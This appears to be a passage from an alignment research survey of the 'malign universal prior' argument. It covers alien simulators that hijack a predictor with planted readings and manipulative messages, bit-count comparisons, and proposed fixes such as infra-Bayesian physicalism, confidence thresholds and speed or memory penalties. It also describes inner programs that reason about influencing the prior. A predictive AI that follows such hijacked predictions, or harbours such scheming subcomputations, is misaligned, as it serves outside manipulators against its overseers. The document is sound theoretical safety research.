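Every program in the prior can use the free code, including programs that contain simulators. Taylor describes the resulting problem for any predictor that reasons about where in the world it is. Suppose some people want to know now what a person would say after thinking in a sealed room for a year. They give the predictor a string of sensor readings whose next bits will come from that person. Alien civilisations spend part of their resources guessing these readings. They then build predictors of the same kind and give them the guessed readings, followed by bits of their own choosing, such as a manipulative message. If the aliens guess well, most of the predictors that have received the people's readings belong to the aliens.

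Excluding simulations doesn't help, because the aliens can build physical replicas of Earth, like those in Dai's comparison, and influence what the person in the room says. Taylor calls these replicas "zoos". A search for the predictor's code finds the machine in each zoo as well as the original.

How much this helps the aliens depends on how the search chooses a place. If there are a thousand zoos for every natural Earth and the program picks a place at random, the zoos have a 10-bit advantage. But another program could pick the first place where the code ever runs. If that instruction takes 3 more bits, the zoos' advantage can't be much more than 3 bits, however many zoos there are, unless the aliens finish one before the original predictor exists.

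In a separate universe, the number of copies stops mattering, because a search there finds only the simulators' copies and prints the same data whether there is one or a trillion. Dai's 40-bit advantage from a trillion copies therefore disappears. But the simulators also benefit when the predictor's code adds no bits to the description. They previously needed 20 bits to choose one of a million important predictors. If they run all million, a search for this predictor's code skips the others, so they no longer need those 20 bits.

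The two remaining factors are the difference between the two universes' laws and initial conditions, and the chance that the simulators run this predictor at all. If the two universes take the same number of bits to describe and one civilisation in a million runs the predictor, the ordinary program has an advantage of about 20 bits.

Taylor also considered weighting each place by how much of the universe depends on the decision made there. A natural Earth would then count for more than a zoo. But the designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If their measure is wrong, the aliens can give the zoos control of a region that scores highly but is worthless. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right before having a working predictor, and reported that Christiano was too.

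The commenter replied that an agent with the right goals needs no separate measure, because it would act as if it were on the Earth where its actions have the largest effects. But the commenter saw that this only moves the problem to how the agent gets its goals. If the agent learns them by predicting a human teacher, simulators who can distort its predictions can also distort its goals.

### Hypotheses without a reading rule

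*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, removes the reading rule from the hypotheses. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe from the outside and what that universe implies about the results of computations. A fixed procedure, the bridge transform, determines which computations the universe runs.

Roughly, a universe runs a computation if something in it depends on the result. The later essay *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives 7 × 9 as an example. If nobody ever works it out, types it into a calculator or lays out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, nothing in the universe depends on the result, so the universe doesn't run the computation.

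One of these computations is the agent's own source code. If the universe runs the code on certain inputs, the agent expects to observe those inputs. If the universe never runs the code, the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis. (The word "infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of sets of probability distributions, with the agent preparing for the worst one in the set. This doesn't affect the bit count here.)

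The bridge transform belongs to the agent's design, so it adds no bits to any particular hypothesis. The ordinary hypothesis no longer needs the 323 bits for reading the camera. Simulators gain nothing by writing data into a simple cell, because no hypothesis reads cells. They have to run the agent's code on the data instead.

The same change affects hypotheses in which something odd happens after a particular observation. Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over the camera. A standard predictor needs only a few extra bits to specify that physics is normal until every pixel goes black and that a constant of nature then changes, because black pixels are a simple pattern in the data. A physicalist hypothesis needs far more bits, because it would have to describe the camera and its pixels in terms of particles and fields.

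In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy claimed that removing bridge rules ends the simulators' "astronomical advantage", though it doesn't eliminate their hypotheses. Without them, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and Kosoy asked what the simulators' hypothesis explains about those laws that the true hypothesis doesn't. It might explain why a constant has exactly the value that simulators like to use, when nothing else does. Kosoy would count that as real evidence of being in a simulation.

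Such evidence would be the same for everyone. The original argument works only from the viewpoint of someone worth manipulating. Kosoy contrasts a powerful AI with a milkmaid, whom simulators have little reason to target. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, but hasn't proved it.

### The 30-bit threshold

Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but not that it solves the problem. Kosoy answered that it would at least make the problem easier to handle with confidence thresholds. A predictor with a threshold stops and asks for help whenever two hypotheses with enough weight disagree. According to Christiano, this fails once the simulators' hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, which leaves less than a billionth for the true hypothesis. For the threshold to work, the true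 hypothesis's description can therefore be at most about 30 bits longer than theirs.

The reason for a limit is the number of interruptions. Suppose the predictor takes account of every hypothesis that starts with at least a thousandth of the weight. At most a thousand hypotheses can qualify. If they all make definite predictions, each answer rules out at least one of them, so the predictor asks fewer than a thousand questions. To protect a true hypothesis with a smaller share, it has to lower the threshold:

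| Simulators' lead | Share of the true hypothesis | Limit on the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 30 bits | about 1 in a billion | about a billion |
| 207 bits | about 1 in 2 × 10^62 | about 2 × 10^62 |

The real number of questions could be much lower than the limit. But with a 207-bit lead, the dilemma Kosoy describes applies. A predictor that pauses at every tiny conflict will always be pausing, and one that leaves some margin will follow the simulators.

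Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules was enough to get within 30 bits, because simulators also benefit from concentrating on important decisions. Xu guessed that this benefit was worth 30 to 40 bits. If the simulators had no other advantage, and Cohen's 20 bits for their decisions were subtracted, their lead would be 10 to 20 bits and a threshold could work. If nearly every civilisation tried to manipulate predictors, the lead would return to 30 to 40 bits. The proposal therefore reduces the gap from hopeless to borderline, though all these figures are guesses.

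Christiano thought that ruling out the simulators' hypotheses would require a decision-based approach. An agent would compare actions by how much of what it values each would achieve, and use universal prediction only as a means to that end. As in Matolcsi's proposal, simulated copies would then hardly count if little of value depended on what happened in them. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism does roughly this. In the later essay, the agent likewise acts mainly on the hypotheses in which it has influence.

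Christiano warned that the protection fails if the agent's values are defined by predictions from its experience, for example if it learns what a human wants.

### Charging for running time

A different repair leaves the reading rules alone and penalises slow programs, as the speed prior does. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a prior in which a program that prints the data in t steps gets a weight of

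> 2^−length / t

Every doubling of the running time adds one bit, so 10^60 steps add about 199 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that strings taking more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, favors short, slow programs more than the newer prior does. Filan and colleagues show that it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weight of 2^(−2 × length) / t. Each bit of length counts twice, so a program that is 100 bits shorter than another can run 2^200 times as long before its weight falls to the other's. Under the newer prior, it can run only 2^100 times as long.

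The ordinary program is slow too. As a crude estimate, updating 10^80 atoms 10^15 times a second for the 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang takes 4 × 10^112 steps, or 374 bits. The number of steps could be far larger on a classical computer, because the known general methods for exact quantum simulation need exponentially more steps as the number of particles grows. A thousand particles could then add something like a thousand bits.

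If simulators run the predictor's universe inside their own, the program for their universe has to do this work and also compute everything else that happens around them. If that makes it a million times slower than the ordinary program, the time penalty adds 20 bits. It would have to be about 2 × 10^62 times slower to cancel a 207-bit lead. So penalizing running time may not change which program wins when both simulate whole universes.

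A penalty of one bit per doubling of the number of steps most helps programs that don't simulate a universe. A model of just the camera and its surroundings might need 10^15 steps, which adds 50 bits instead of 374. But the 324 bits saved are only about 40 bytes, and a description of a room would normally take much more than that. The penalty therefore helps local models, but probably not enough to make them the shortest overall, unless exact simulation of the universe takes exponential time.

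A steeper penalty on computation would have a larger effect. Taylor mentions Christiano's view that neural networks are probably benign if they have no weight sharing, meaning they never use the same parameter in two places. Every step of the calculation then needs its own parameters. If each step needed just one bit, 10^60 steps would add 10^60 bits instead of 199, and no program containing a universe could compete.

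Cohen has worked on penalizing models for memory use instead of computation time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent whose actions affect only a closed room during each episode. The proof assumes that any accurate model that also represents how those actions affect the outside world needs more memory than the true model of the room. Under this assumption, an agent with a severe enough memory penalty probably ends up planning with a harmless model. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves a later version of the result. Both results describe the agent's eventual behavior, so they don't rule out a harmful forecast early on. The assumption about memory is also doubtful if a model can represent the outside world without simulating it.

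### Reasoning about simulators without running them

Taylor raised this possibility as an objection to the speed prior. A hypothesis that Earth is a zoo could consist of the laws of physics and a general reasoning procedure, without containing the surrounding universe. The procedure would estimate how likely Earth is to be a zoo and what its keepers would want. Such a program could be short and fast, so the 199-bit penalty for running 10^60 steps would not apply.

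A commenter asked how the program would determine which bits to print without simulating the aliens, and didn't see why it would get more weight than a program for an Earth that aliens never touch. A fast model of Earth partly answers the first question, because the program can use it to predict the camera's output until the intervention. The program needs to account for the aliens' wishes only for the few bits they change, and rough information about those wishes may be enough.

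The second question is harder for Taylor. A program that reasons well can work out fast approximations to physics, so it may be shorter than a program that lists them all. But an equally capable reasoner that never concludes it is in a zoo can do the same. The zoo program has an advantage over that reasoner only if its way of reasoning is simpler, or if simulators are the best explanation of what it knows.

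*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives another reason to doubt that speed is enough. Xu credits it to the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program can run other programs that are not designed to be fast. For example, it might search for a neural network and use the first adequate one it finds, because looking for a faster one would take more time than it would save. That network could spend its excess running time reasoning about how to influence the prior.

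Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power very badly. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* similarly thought that a predictor using the most efficient possible algorithm would be safe, since no hypothesis inside it could predict better with the same resources, but added that the algorithms people build are usually not that efficient.

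Kosoy disagreed with Christiano about the waste. In Kosoy's view, the predictor infers what the simulators would do from a general theory of which universes contain civilisations and what those civilisations want, rather than by running the simulators. This takes no more computing power than other abstract reasoning, so a penalty on running time would hardly affect it.
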